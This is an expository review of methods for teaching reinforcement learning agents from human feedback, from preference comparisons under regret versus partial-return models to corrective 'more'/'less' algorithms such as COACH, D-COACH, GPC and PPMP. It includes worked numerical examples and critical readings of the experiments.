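To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and loses a small number of points for each move. After excluding people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They calculated the average penalty, defined above, under each assumption. It was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also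 tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

Regret therefore describes these people's choices better, but still not well. Penalties of 0.62 and 0.57 mean that the models typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 54% and 57%. Ties account for part of the penalties, since no prediction can score below 0.69 on a tie. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the van learned near-optimal behaviour more often under the regret assumption. With about 180 or more, it always did so under both assumptions, although the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help the partial return model. Without those clips, the partial return model led to worse behaviour than moving at random.

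The researchers' theoretical objection to partial return holds however people think. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same and comparisons cannot show which reward is right. But in the example above, the change turns a penalty of 1 per step into a gain of 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem because they had removed early endings from their tasks, so an agent could not gain or lose by making an attempt longer. Under regret, the predicted choices differ between the two rewards, because the added constant changes which actions are best.

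If people judge by regret, a program that assumes they judge by partial return will fit its network to the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper, identifies that quantity as the advantage under the best policy. An agent could then choose the action the network scores highest in each state, as TAMER does, without adding up future scores.

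The regret model also has a weakness, because it assumes that people can recognise the best play. Another experiment, in *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people respond to more than regret. It showed people clips from recordings of an expert program opening a window with a robot arm, and asked which clip did more to achieve the task. People clearly preferred clips from later in the recording. An expert's clips should contain almost no regret wherever they begin, so a person who judged by regret alone would have had little reason to prefer either clip. The preference may reflect the wording of the question, which asked about progress. Because of this preference, comparing an early stage with a late one reveals little about how to do either. *STAIR* made learning more efficient by pairing clips from the same stage.

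### Training people to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit a chosen formula instead of looking for a formula that fit people better. They used the delivery game again. In one experiment, the screen showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 people its regret, while a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers. The answers of both groups that saw numbers moved significantly towards the quantity shown, and the program learned better rewards from them. Cao's volunteers could see total rewards, so their answers are a poor guide to how people choose unaided.

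A real project cannot display these numbers, because computing them requires the reward it is trying to learn. The researchers therefore taught people to work out either regret or partial return for themselves, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training brought people's answers closer to the intended formula, but only the training in regret led to better learned rewards. The program still learned comparatively poor rewards from the people trained in partial return.

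The benefit of the regret training did not carry over to a new task. When people learned the method in the delivery game and then judged clips from an unfamiliar spaceship game, those trained in partial return still followed it, while those trained in regret did no better than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to work out and people also had to learn the new game. The regret group did report more trouble concentrating and following the method. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, significant for only some combinations of formula and task.

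The researchers expect such training to matter less for language models, where raters usually compare single answers and the different formulas largely coincide.

### A comparison and a correction

When the pendulum's motor pushes too weakly, a teacher who sends "more" immediately changes the agent's target torque. A teacher who compares behaviours can teach the same thing only after the program has recorded two clips in which the pushes differ. The robot clips in Christiano's experiments lasted 15 to 60 steps each, so one comparison can cover 30 to 120 actions.

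Even then, the answer changes only the reward model. The agent still has to learn by trial and error that a stronger push earns more reward. In Ibarz's experiments, people answered a batch of questions about every six hours, and the agent took about 1.2 million steps between batches. That many steps is practical in simulation but usually not on a physical robot. An answer about a recording also comes too late to stop a bad movement.

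The delay also has advantages. The rater can watch at leisure and need not be present while the agent practises, and each answer is tied to specific clips, however late it comes.

Like a correction, a comparison does not show the size of the difference. If one clip is worth 10 points, a rater gives the same answer whether the other is worth 11 or 100. A wrong correction moves the action the wrong way in one state and, if the policy is a neural network, in similar states. A wrong comparison instead changes the reward model, and because the agent tries to maximise the reward that the model predicts, it may seek out situations that the model overrates.

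Comparing behaviours requires less knowledge of how to perform the task than correcting them does. The people who taught the simulated robot to backflip only had to recognise which of two clips looked more like a backflip. To teach it with "more" and "less", they would have had to know whether to increase or decrease the torque at each joint at each moment of the jump.

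## Corrections to the action itself, 2008 to 2019

A learner told only that an action is bad has more directions to try when its actions have more dimensions. The pendulum's torque can only go up or down, but if the racing car's steering, acceleration and brake are all wrong, there are eight combinations of directions. A teacher who can say "more" or "less" for each dimension identifies the right combination directly.

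People also seem to want to teach this way. Sophie's players used rewards to ask for the next action, and *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) cites such behaviour as a reason to let teachers correct actions instead of rating them.

### Advice operators

The forerunner of these methods is *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008), in which a teacher first showed a wheeled Segway robot how to drive to a chosen position. The robot then tried the task itself, and the teacher gave advice on that attempt. An *advice operator* is a small program that turns one kind of advice into a numerical correction. As an invented example, an operator for "slow down" might multiply the recorded speed by 0.9 at every time step the teacher selects. The robot adds each corrected step to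 its training data as if the teacher had demonstrated it.

The robot reached its target more often and more accurately after the advice, and did at least as well as a robot that learned only from demonstrations. Argall, Browning and Veloso later compared the two methods in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (2012) and found that feedback improved the policy more than further demonstrations did, and with fewer examples. One of the researchers did all the teaching, so the result is weak evidence of how well other people would use the operators.

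Wout (2019), in the master's thesis *Policy Learning with Human Teachers*, objects that the operators are specific to one application and that someone with programming knowledge must write them before teaching can start.

### Corrective COACH

Corrective COACH, which Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced in 2015, needs only "more" or "less" as feedback on each action dimension. Celemin's doctoral thesis, *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018), gives everyday examples of such corrections: use more force, reduce the speed, go further left.

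The policy is a weighted sum of *radial basis functions*, which are smooth bumps spread over the possible states. Each bump is high near its own centre and almost zero elsewhere, so changing its weight changes the action only in neighbouring states. If φ(s) lists the heights of the bumps in state s and θ lists their weights, the action is

a = θᵀφ(s)

A second model uses the same bumps with different weights, ψ, to predict the teacher's corrections:

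H(s) = ψᵀφ(s)

When the teacher sends a signal h, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It moves the prediction towards the signal: ψ ← ψ + β(h − H(s))φ(s).
2. It sets the learning rate from the new prediction: α = |H(s)| + c, where the small constant c keeps learning from stopping altogether.
3. It moves the action in the direction the teacher indicated: θ ← θ + α h e φ(s).

The number e is an assumed size for the error, which the designer chooses before training. When the teacher is silent, neither model changes.

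For example, one bump of height 1 covers a single pendulum state, with β = 0.3, e = 0.8 and c = 0. The torque starts at 0.5 and the best torque is 1.5.

| Signal | Prediction H | Step | New torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More" | 0.30 | +0.24 | 0.74 |
| "More" | 0.51 | +0.41 | 1.15 |
| "More" | 0.66 | +0.53 | 1.67 |
| "Less" | 0.16 | −0.13 | 1.55 |

The steps grow while the teacher keeps correcting in the same direction and shrink as soon as the teacher reverses, because a reversal usually means the torque has just passed the right value. If the signals kept alternating, the prediction would swing between about 0.18 and −0.18, and each step would be about 0.14.

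The same rule limits the damage from a slip of the finger. If the "less" in the last row had been a mistake, it would have moved the torque the wrong way by only 0.13. But it would also have weakened the next correct signal, which would move the torque by 0.33 instead of 0.61. The rule also makes learning start slowly, because the first correction in any region produces a small step, even though the action there is probably far from right.

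For fast tasks, corrective COACH can use TAMER's credit calculation to spread each signal over several recent states. It can also translate a correction about movement into a change in the action. On a real pendulum, teachers used the arrow keys to show where the weight should go, and the program converted this into more or less voltage, so teachers didn't have to remember that "more" can mean a gentler push when the torque is negative.

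On four standard problems, corrective COACH learned faster and ended with better policies than the evaluative methods and reinforcement learning algorithms it was compared with. Celemin reports in his thesis that his methods, some of which also use a programmed reward, learned between 3 and more than 40 times as fast as other techniques, depending on the problem. Many of these tasks involved balancing, where an onlooker can easily see which way a correction should go. The advantage may be smaller on tasks where the right direction is hard to see.

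### Corrections combined with trial and error

An agent that learns only from corrections can become no better than its teacher's judgement allows. In 2019, Celemin, Ruiz-del-Solar and Jens Kober therefore combined corrective COACH with *policy search*, a form of reinforcement learning that tries out several variants of a policy and scores each with a programmed cost. Their algorithm made ten attempts and then averaged the ten sets of policy weights, giving each attempt an influence proportional to

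exp(−R / λ)

Here R is the attempt's cost, rescaled so that the best of the ten gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and λ determines how much more the best attempts count than the others. With λ = 0.25, the best attempt counts about 7 times as much as one with R = 0.5 and 55 times as much as the worst.

In the sequential version, a person taught first and policy search then refined the result. In the simultaneous version, the person kept correcting the agent during the attempts, and these corrections replaced random exploration. If the corrections made the policy worse, the bad attempts had little influence on the average. Each attempt started from the policy as the teacher had left it, because the researchers reasoned that returning to random variants would make teachers think the agent was rejecting their advice.

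They first tested both versions on cart pole with a simulated teacher that was wrong 0%, 20% or 40% of the time. Corrective COACH alone improved fastest at first but ended with worse policies than the two combined versions, and errors hurt it most. The simultaneous version overtook it after about 30 attempts with an error-free teacher, 40 with 20% errors and 90 with 40%. At error rates of 0% and 20%, the simultaneous version also outperformed the trained policy that the simulated teacher used as its standard.

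Five people then taught the agents. On cart pole, every method that used their corrections learned about five times as fast as policy search alone. On the real pendulum, policy search needed seven times as many attempts to match the performance people had reached with corrective COACH in 20 attempts. In a third task, a robot arm had to learn which joint angles would bring its tip to a given point. Both combinations had an average error of 7 millimetres, 40% less than corrective COACH alone. People had trouble judging depth by eye, so the measured distance was more useful for the final adjustments.

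The participants also tried to do the tasks themselves by remote control. Even after practice, they never balanced the pendulum and could keep the other balancing systems up for only a few seconds, but they could teach agents to balance them. This is good evidence that people can correct skills they cannot demonstrate, at least when the mistakes are visible.

PPMP, by Scholten and colleagues, also combines corrections with a programmed reward, but inside a deep reinforcement learning agent.

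### A neural network with a memory

Radial basis functions become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Four bumps along each of cart pole's four variables make 256, and the same density with eight variables would require 65,536. A camera image has far more variables. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore replaced the bumps with a neural network in D-COACH. For each correction, the program computes a target action, a + h·e, and trains the network to produce it in that state. D-COACH has no model of the teacher, so e, the size of the assumed error, stays fixed.

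Like Deep TAMER, D-COACH stores its training examples in a *replay buffer* and reuses them. In tests with a simulated teacher, agents with a buffer learned more from a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time than agents without one learned from a perfect teacher.

Stored targets can become outdated, however. Suppose the teacher says "more" at a torque of 0.5 and the program stores a target of 0.9. If later corrections raise the torque to 1.3, retraining on the old target pulls it back toward 0.9. The buffer limited this problem by keeping only the latest 200 corrections on cart pole and 1,000 in the racing game.

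The simulated teacher also gave corrections unusually often. On cart pole it began by correcting 60% of the time steps, about 13 per second, then gradually made fewer corrections. Ten people also taught agents, with about five minutes to practise each task. On cart pole, their agents did worse than those taught by the error-free simulated teacher, but learned much faster than Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions.

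In the racing game, people taught better when one key corrected several dimensions of the action at once, so that "left" also meant less acceleration. After about 75 minutes of corrections from an experienced teacher, the car scored an average of 903 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. The reinforcement learning programs in the same comparison scored between 343 and 906. With D-COACH, a small physical robot car also learned to follow a track from its camera images, without a programmed reward.

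### Step sizes from uncertainty

Wout and colleagues returned to the idea of adapting the step size in Gaussian Process Coach (GPC). A *Gaussian process* predicts a value by comparing a new case with stored ones, and also calculates a standard deviation, σ, that shows how uncertain the prediction is. The value of σ is small close to stored cases and large far from them. GPC uses one Gaussian process for the policy and another for the teacher's corrections, and sets its step to

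r = σₚ(s) + σₕ(s, a) + c

The first term is large in states where the teacher has not yet corrected anything. The second is large when the teacher has not yet commented on this action in this state. If the teacher says "more" several times in a row, the torque keeps reaching new values, so σₕ stays high and the steps stay large. If the teacher alternates between "more" and "less", the torque returns to values that have already received feedback, and the steps shrink. Corrective COACH adapts in a similar way after a few signals, but GPC can take large steps from the first signal.

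A Gaussian process normally blends nearby examples, so an old torque of 0.5 would pull the prediction below a new target of 0.9. To avoid this, when GPC already has an example close to the current state, it replaces the most similar one with the new target.

The uncertainty can also show when the agent needs help. To test this on cart pole, the researchers made a simulated teacher with 10% errors more likely to respond when σₕ was high. Agents learned faster this way than with the same amount of feedback at random moments, and they learned fastest when GPC also adapted its steps. The adaptive steps were no larger on average than the fixed ones, about 0.04 according to Wout, so the benefit came from taking the large ones first. (The published paper gives the fixed step as 0.4, apparently a misprint.)

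No person took part in this test. Wout notes that a real teacher would need a way to see the agent's uncertainty, and time to take it in before responding. Displaying uncertainty could also backfire, as it may have done with the Tetris trainers who pressed more keys but did not train better agents.

### Real teachers did better than a faulty program

The main experiments compared GPC with corrective COACH on the pendulum, cart pole and Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. A simulated teacher corrected 5% of the time steps for each action dimension and gave the wrong direction 0%, 10% or 20% of the time. Four people then taught the same tasks without knowing which algorithm they were using. Each had two practice runs and two recorded runs with every algorithm on every task.

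| Task | Simulated teacher without errors | Simulated teacher with 10% or 20% errors | Four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | GPC learned faster; final results were similar | GPC's lead shrank | Both algorithms did about as well as possible |
| Cart pole | GPC did better | GPC coped well; corrective COACH was fragile | Both did about as well as possible |
| Lunar Lander | GPC succeeded; corrective COACH failed | GPC succeeded; corrective COACH failed | GPC succeeded; corrective COACH failed |

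The simulated comparison somewhat favoured GPC on the first two tasks, because the teacher's reference policy had come from a person training GPC. On Lunar Lander, where the reference was a conventional controller, corrective COACH failed because the researchers could not find a workable arrangement of bumps for eight state variables. They had to choose 24 numbers to place the bumps, compared with eight scale settings for GPC.

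On cart pole, the simulated teacher's errors made corrective COACH unreliable, yet the same algorithm worked well with people, who presumably made errors too. Wout and colleagues suggest that people watch the effects of their corrections and adapt, repeating a correction when it has too little effect.

The earlier pendulum example shows why repetition would help. A mistaken "less" reduces the prediction from 0.66 to 0.16, but three quick presses of "more" raise it to 0.41, 0.59 and 0.71. By the third press, the steps are larger than before the mistake. A program that corrects a random 5% of time steps sends a signal only once every 20 time steps on average, even when the pole is about to fall.

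This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the researchers did not measure how often people repeated themselves or how often they were wrong. The four teachers may have made errors less than 10% of the time, or given more feedback than the program. Each algorithm also had only eight recorded runs on each task. But the 2019 experiments with policy search offer some support for the explanation. On cart pole, agents improved more steadily with people than with the simulated teacher, although they ended with worse policies. Celemin and his co-authors thought that people adapted their advice to the agent's current policy, while the program always pushed the agent towards the same trained policy. The trainers of Knox and Stone's maze robot had also adapted, by switching from praise to punishment.

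A simulated teacher can therefore make an algorithm look more fragile than it would be with people. But repeating a correction helps only if its direction is right. A person who has misread the situation and sees no improvement may press the wrong key again, and corrective COACH takes larger steps when the signals are consistent. A teacher also cannot make up for a learner that cannot represent a good policy, as the failures on Lunar Lander show.

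### A push on the robot's arm

A person can correct a robot arm by pushing it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, explain that robots usually treat a push as a disturbance. At best, the arm gives way safely, then resumes its original movement when the person lets go. Yet people often push on purpose because the robot is doing the task wrong. Unlike a takeover, a push need not supply the whole movement, but the robot can still use it to learn something about its *objective*, meaning what a good movement should achieve.

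Andrea Bajcsy and others developed a method for this in 2017. A typical objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the arm above a table, and the robot has to infer the weights the person has in mind. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, describe the 2017 update as similar to this rule, where w stands for the weights and φ for the features:

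w ← w + φ(movement after the push) − φ(planned movement)

In an invented example, a robot arm carries a cup 0.6 metres above a table, and height has a weight of 0 in the robot's score. A person pushes the arm down to 0.4 metres, so the weight changes by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Lower movements now score better, so the robot can plan the rest of its route closer to the table.

A "less" in corrective COACH changes the action in the current state and similar ones, whereas a push changes the robot's objective and so may affect parts of the movement that the person didn't correct. One push can therefore teach the robot a lot, but an accidental push can also do more harm. A person who wants to lower the cup may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that treats the whole push as intentional will learn to prefer tilted cups. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning and tried to reduce it. They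 report that learning from pushes improved both the robot's performance and people's satisfaction.

According to Schmittle and colleagues, the 2017 method did not allow for noise in the pushes, but Losey and O'Malley did so in 2018 with a *Kalman filter*, a standard way of combining uncertain measurements. The filter moves an estimate only part of the way towards each new observation:

share of the distance moved = (variance of the estimate) / (variance of the estimate + variance of the observation)

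As a simpler example than a set of weights, a robot estimating the preferred height of the cup might start at 0.6 metres and then feel a push to 0.4. If both values are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 0.5. If the variance of the push is nine times that of the initial estimate, the estimate falls only to 0.58. A single accidental push then has little effect, but several in the same direction still change the robot's behaviour. The robot in the study updated its estimate only after finishing the movement.

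A person may also use several pushes for one purpose, such as moving a robot arm sideways and then down to guide it around an obstacle. Neither push shows that purpose by itself. Earlier methods that learned during the movement compared each push with what the robot had been doing just before. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) proposes learning from the whole sequence instead.

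## Steering a deep reinforcement learning agent with binary corrections, 2019

An agent that learns only from corrections has no other signal to check them against. If the teacher says "less" where "more" was right, the agent follows the correction, and only a later correction can undo the mistake. In 2019, Scholten and colleagues introduced Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP), an algorithm in which the agent uses corrections to decide what to try and learns from the environment reward whether the result was good.

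Celemin, Ruiz-del-Solar and Kober had combined corrections with a programmed cost, but their policy search scored whole attempts. PPMP adds corrections to a deep reinforcement learning agent, which trains neural networks on individual steps. Scholten and colleagues believed they were the first to use binary corrections to speed up such an agent.

### Four premises

PPMP's first premise, taken from Knox and Stone and from Advise, is that feedback should change the action immediately. Advise chooses among a few possible moves, but a torque can take infinitely many values, so PPMP shifts the torque itself.

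Early corrections are also coarse, because the teacher is trying to convey the general idea while the agent still performs badly. PPMP assumes that the teacher ignores errors smaller than an eighth of the action range, which is 0.5 on the pendulum.

The algorithm then does the fine-tuning, since it is more precise than a person and reacts faster. In Gaussian Process Coach, the same four researchers, Wout and colleagues, also expected coarse corrections first, but they used no environment reward, so the teacher had to supply the later refinements too.

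Finally, the agent should weigh its own policy and the teacher's advice by how uncertain each is. This idea came from Advise and from the Kalman filter that Losey and O'Malley used for pushes on a robot arm. They estimated how uncertain the corrections were, whereas PPMP treats the teacher's imprecision as a fixed number and estimates only the agent's uncertainty.

### The agent underneath

PPMP extends DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from the environment reward alone. Scholten's 2019 master's thesis, which has the same title as the paper, explains both in more detail. DDPG trains its critic to match this target:

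r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the actor would take in the next state, s′. Sophie's Q-learning used the best action in the table instead, but a program can't look up every possible torque to find the best one.

The critic then trains the actor. Because the critic is a neural network, the program can calculate how its estimate would change if the torque were slightly larger. Training raises the torque in that state if the estimate would rise and lowers it if the estimate would fall. In effect, the critic provides a "more" or "less" signal, and a size, for every state in the training data. These signals are poor early on because the critic has had little data to learn from.

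DDPG stores up to a million steps and retrains on random samples of 64. It can learn from any stored step, including one where the agent took an action its policy would not have chosen. This makes human corrections easy to add, because DDPG stores a corrected torque and the reward that followed just as it would any other step.

Without human feedback, DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions. This can be slow, especially in Mountain Car, where the agent earns 100 points for reaching a flag at the top of the hill and loses a little for every push. Until the car happens to reach the flag, the agent can learn only that pushing loses points.

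### How far to move the action

A teacher's "more" has no size, so PPMP calculates one from the agent's uncertainty. The actor network ends in ten separate output layers, called heads, and each proposes an action. The program picks one head at random to control the whole attempt. It also computes the variance of the ten proposals, on the assumption that the heads disagree most where the agent has learned least. It compares that variance with the fixed variance of the feedback:

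G = (policy variance) / (policy variance + feedback variance)

This is the Kalman filter's formula from the robot-arm example. A binary correction contains no measured position to move towards, so PPMP uses G to scale a preset distance:

size of the correction = 0.5 G + 0.25

The result is a share of the action range, which has a width of 4 on the pendulum.

| Policy variance | G | Share of the range | Change in torque |
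|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the feedback variance | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| Equal to the feedback variance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 times the feedback variance | 0.09 | about 0.30 | about 1.2 |

The smallest correction, 0.25, is twice the error that the teacher is supposed to ignore. If the teacher corrects the agent only when the torque is off by more than 0.5, and always in the right direction, then a step of 1.0 always brings the torque closer to the best value. For example, if the torque is 0.5 and the best value is 1.1, the step raises the torque to 1.5 and reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.4.

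Scholten and colleagues give two other reasons for a minimum. A teacher who sees no reaction gets frustrated. The heads may also agree with one another and still be wrong, and a correction scaled only by their disagreement would then vanish.

Larger steps can overshoot. The researchers accept this because an agent acting strongly in the wrong direction needs a big change to reverse its action, and because learning from the environment reward will refine the action later.

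With the published settings, however, corrections would rarely scale gradually as they do in the table. The feedback variance is 10⁻⁸ in the paper and 10⁻⁹ in the thesis tables. If the ten proposed torques have a standard deviation of only 0.01, their variance is 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times the paper's figure, so G is 0.9999. G falls to one half only when the standard deviation is down to 0.0001. Unless the heads agree almost exactly, every correction therefore moves the torque by about 3, and a single "more" produces full power from any starting point above −1.

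The researchers did not compare this rule with a fixed step and, according to the thesis, never checked how well the heads' disagreement reflects the agent's real ability. PPMP's results therefore show that large corrections work on these tasks, but not that weighting by uncertainty made any difference.

### Remembering corrections, and when to ignore them

If a teacher corrects one step in twenty, a random sample of 64 stored steps contains about three corrected ones, so the agent would learn from them slowly. PPMP therefore has another network, the *predictor*, which trains only on corrected steps. It stores 1,600 of them and learns to propose the corrected action in any state, so the agent can use earlier corrections when the teacher gives no new ones.

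At every time step, the finished algorithm does the following:

1. The active head proposes an action, and the program adds random noise.
2. The predictor proposes an action, also with some noise.
3. The program takes whichever of the two the critic rates higher.
4. If the teacher sends a correction, the program shifts that action in the direction given and stores the result for the predictor.
5. The agent carries out the action, stores the step with its environment reward, and retrains all the networks.

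The third step solves the problem of when to switch from the predictor to the policy, which Griffith's group had handled with a schedule. The predictor is most useful at the start, when the policy is worthless, and becomes a handicap once the policy is better than the teacher's rough advice. The right moment to switch is hard to choose by hand and differs between tasks. Because the critic chooses between the two, the policy takes over state by state as it improves.

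It also eases the problem of outdated corrections. *From Action Labels to Sets* notes that this problem often forces methods like D-COACH to keep only recent corrections. PPMP can keep corrections longer, because an outdated proposal is harmless if the critic rates the policy's own action higher.

When Scholten let the predictor act from the very beginning, the agent could do well immediately and then collapse, probably because its experience had too little variety for the networks to learn from. PPMP therefore gathers 1,500 uncorrected steps before it turns the predictor on. The predictor then has full control until 4,000 steps have passed, which gives the critic time to learn before it begins choosing between the two proposals. These two numbers needed little tuning. Scholten tried twelve combinations on the pendulum, with five runs each, and all of them succeeded.

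### Results with a simulated teacher

The main experiments used Pendulum and Mountain Car, with ten runs of up to 200 attempts for each algorithm. The simulated teacher, which used a trained policy as its standard, gave fewer corrections over time. It ignored differences below an eighth of the range when correcting PPMP, but not when correcting D-COACH, which does not assume that the teacher ignores small differences. The researchers also tested PMP, a version of PPMP without the predictor.

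| Algorithm | Learns from | Pendulum | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Reward | Learned a good policy after the longest spell of poor scores | Did not solve the task |
| D-COACH | Corrections | Improved somewhat, then stopped when corrections ended after 100 attempts | Did better than DDPG, but some runs needed more corrections |
| PMP | Both | Somewhat behind PPMP | Most runs succeeded quickly, a few never did |
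| PPMP | Both | Good after about 10 attempts, and the best and most consistent after about 50 | Reached the flag within a few attempts, sometimes on the first |

PPMP also needed fewer corrections than PMP, so the predictor saved the teacher work as well as time. The difference in corrections between PPMP and D-COACH is less informative, because the teacher's threshold already filtered out PPMP's small errors.

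Scholten and colleagues then reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the corrections at random. According to the paper, D-COACH fails at error rates beyond 10%. In the thesis, almost every D-COACH run on Mountain Car with any errors failed to reach the flag. PPMP ended up about as good as it had been with a perfect teacher, even at 30%.

D-COACH had appeared much more robust to wrong corrections on cart pole, where Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a simulated teacher that corrected more often than Scholten's. Frequent corrections give an agent more chances to recover from a wrong one. Because the 10% limit was found on two tasks with one teaching schedule, it can't be treated as a general property of learning from corrections. The comparison is also uneven because PPMP had a source of information that D-COACH does not use.

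### Three people on each task

For each of the two tasks, three people aged 20 to 30 taught both algorithms. They saw a demonstration, had one practice run, and then did four recorded runs with each algorithm, in random order. If the agent wasn't learning, they had to keep going for at least ten minutes before giving up.

On the pendulum, PPMP did about as well with people as with the simulated teacher. D-COACH failed in 11 of its 12 runs, although people corrected it a great deal. In the experiments by Wout and colleagues, the four people who taught this task succeeded with corrections alone, without a reward, so the failures in Scholten's experiment were probably due to D-COACH or its settings rather than the teachers.

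On Mountain Car, the PPMP agent soon reached the flag, and after about 25 attempts people largely stopped correcting it, presumably because they thought it had finished learning. It hadn't, and its scores dropped for a while before it recovered by itself. An agent that depended on corrections would not have recovered. Results with D-COACH varied enormously. Some runs solved the task for good, but in one the car got stuck driving to the left.

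People gave more corrections on the pendulum task than the simulated teacher did, with similar results. Scholten suggests several reasons. Holding down a key sends a burst of signals, people may have been making up for earlier mistakes or late reactions, and some of the feedback may have been unnecessary. The experiment recorded no correct answers to compare the feedback with, so nobody knows how often these people were wrong.

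The labels on individual results in the thesis begin with one of four pairs of letters, and two of these, "dw" and "js", match the initials of Daan Wout and Jan Scholten. Judging only from these labels, Wout and Scholten may have taken part in the human runs themselves. If so, two-thirds of the human runs on each task came from people who knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

### A teacher that could fly but not land

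The third task was Lunar Lander, where the agent steers a spacecraft with two controls. It earns 100 to 140 points for flying to the landing site and another 100 for coming gently to rest, and it loses 100 for crashing. The simulated teacher for this task used a policy that had learned to fly without crashing but not to land.

The PPMP agent outperformed its teacher. Corrections helped it reach the landing site, and it then learned from the environment reward how to land, which added about the last 100 points to its score. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* mentions the possibility of outperforming the expert as a general reason to combine corrections with reinforcement learning.

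This is also the closest the experiments came to a systematic error. A program that compares the agent with a policy that only hovers should correct the agent whenever it tries to come down. Scholten doesn't report how often that happened, and the corrections became rarer as training went on, so the agent may have done most of its landing practice without being corrected.

### Why wrong corrections did little harm

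When a teacher wrongly says "less", the PPMP agent applies a bad torque once. The critic then learns from the low reward, which is accurate information about that torque. DDPG does not train the actor to copy corrections.

The wrong torque does enter the predictor's memory, but the critic provides a second safeguard. If it estimates −410 for the predictor's action and −370 for the policy's, the agent follows the policy. The pendulum results fit this account. Errors hurt PPMP between roughly the 10th and the 20th attempt, when the predictor was in control and the critic was not yet choosing between the two actions. After the 20th attempt the effect was hardly noticeable, and after the 50th it was gone. PMP, which has no predictor, was the least affected by errors on this task.

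Averaging also reduces the effect of the teacher's mistakes. The predictor minimises its squared error, so its output is close to the average of the corrected actions for similar states. If the torque is 0.5, the corrections are of the smallest size, and the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, then four-fifths of the stored targets are 1.5 and one-fifth are −0.5. Their average is 1.1, which is still better than 0.5 if the best torque is 1.5.

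Consistent errors don't average out, and the researchers tested only those of the teacher that couldn't land. Such errors would fill the predictor's memory with the same wrong target. Only the critic could then keep the agent from following that target, and the critic needs rewards that distinguish good actions from bad ones. The pendulum task provides these at every step, but in Mountain Car the critic has little information until the car first reaches the flag, and a teacher who consistently pushed the wrong way could delay that indefinitely.

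The critic also cannot block a correction. It rates the two proposals first, and the program then shifts the higher-rated one by up to three-quarters of the range, regardless of how the critic would rate the result. In a simulator, a bad action loses a few points. Scholten warns in the thesis that such rough changes could damage a physical machine, and considers further work on this part, such as smoothing the corrections, essential before anyone uses PPMP on one.

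PPMP also does not account for the teacher's reaction time. In the human tests, people supervised about 60 attempts at the pendulum in ten minutes. Each attempt took about 10 seconds and had 200 steps, so a step lasted about 0.05 seconds. With the usual human delay, a correction refers to an action the agent took 4 to 16 steps ago, but PPMP applies it to the current one. The simulated teacher had no delay. PPMP still worked with people, which is encouraging, but on the pendulum the right direction often stays the same for several steps in a row, so a late correction can still be right. Scholten proposes spreading each correction over recent steps when training the predictor, much as TAMER does with approval.

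PPMP's most basic requirement is a good environment reward, so it suits tasks where someone has written one but learning from it is too slow. If the reward is wrong, the safeguard against bad corrections can also reject good ones, because the critic cannot tell a mistaken teacher from a mistaken reward. Murphy's football-playing agent, for example, might try a teacher's suggestion to shoot, find that it earned less than the bonus for another touch, and go back to touching the ball.

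### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the PPMP experiments, and the researchers never tried PPMP on a real robot. Later projects have arrived at similar designs in other ways. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) also use a learned model of directional feedback to guide a deep reinforcement learning agent's exploration. They do not cite PPMP and were apparently unaware of it.

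*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) uses the same division of labour, with preference comparisons instead of corrections. People without special expertise indicate which of two situations is closer to the goal, and the agent explores in that direction. It learns how to reach goals from its own recorded experience, without using the comparisons as a reward. According to the paper, wrong answers slow exploration but do not change the policy the agent eventually converges to. PPMP relies on similar reasoning but has no such guarantee, and in practice an agent that explores in the wrong places may run out of attempts.

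A more direct relative comes from Javier Ruiz-del-Solar, the co-inventor of corrective COACH. Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2024), in *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals*, train the policy on both signals at once and adjust the balance according to how well the agent is doing. The quantity to minimise is

z × (reinforcement learning loss) + λ (1 − z) × (imitation loss)

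where z is the share of recent attempts that succeeded, and λ keeps the two parts comparable in strength. The imitation loss can come from full actions to copy or from "more" and "less", which the program turns into targets as D-COACH does. At the start z is 0 and the agent learns only from the teacher. When 90% of attempts succeed, the teacher's part has a weight of only a tenth, before the adjustment by λ.

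They applied this to a wheeled robot that has to reach a nearby target without a map. In simulation, the method reached the same level of performance as reinforcement learning alone with about a quarter of the experience. Its policies succeeded in 96% of attempts in a separate test environment and worked on a real robot without major adjustments.

Here the corrections shape the policy itself, so a bad teacher can do more damage than in PPMP. If the advice is misleading enough to keep the agent from succeeding, z stays low and the advice keeps most of its weight. The experiments did not test this, because a scripted navigation program gave all the advice.

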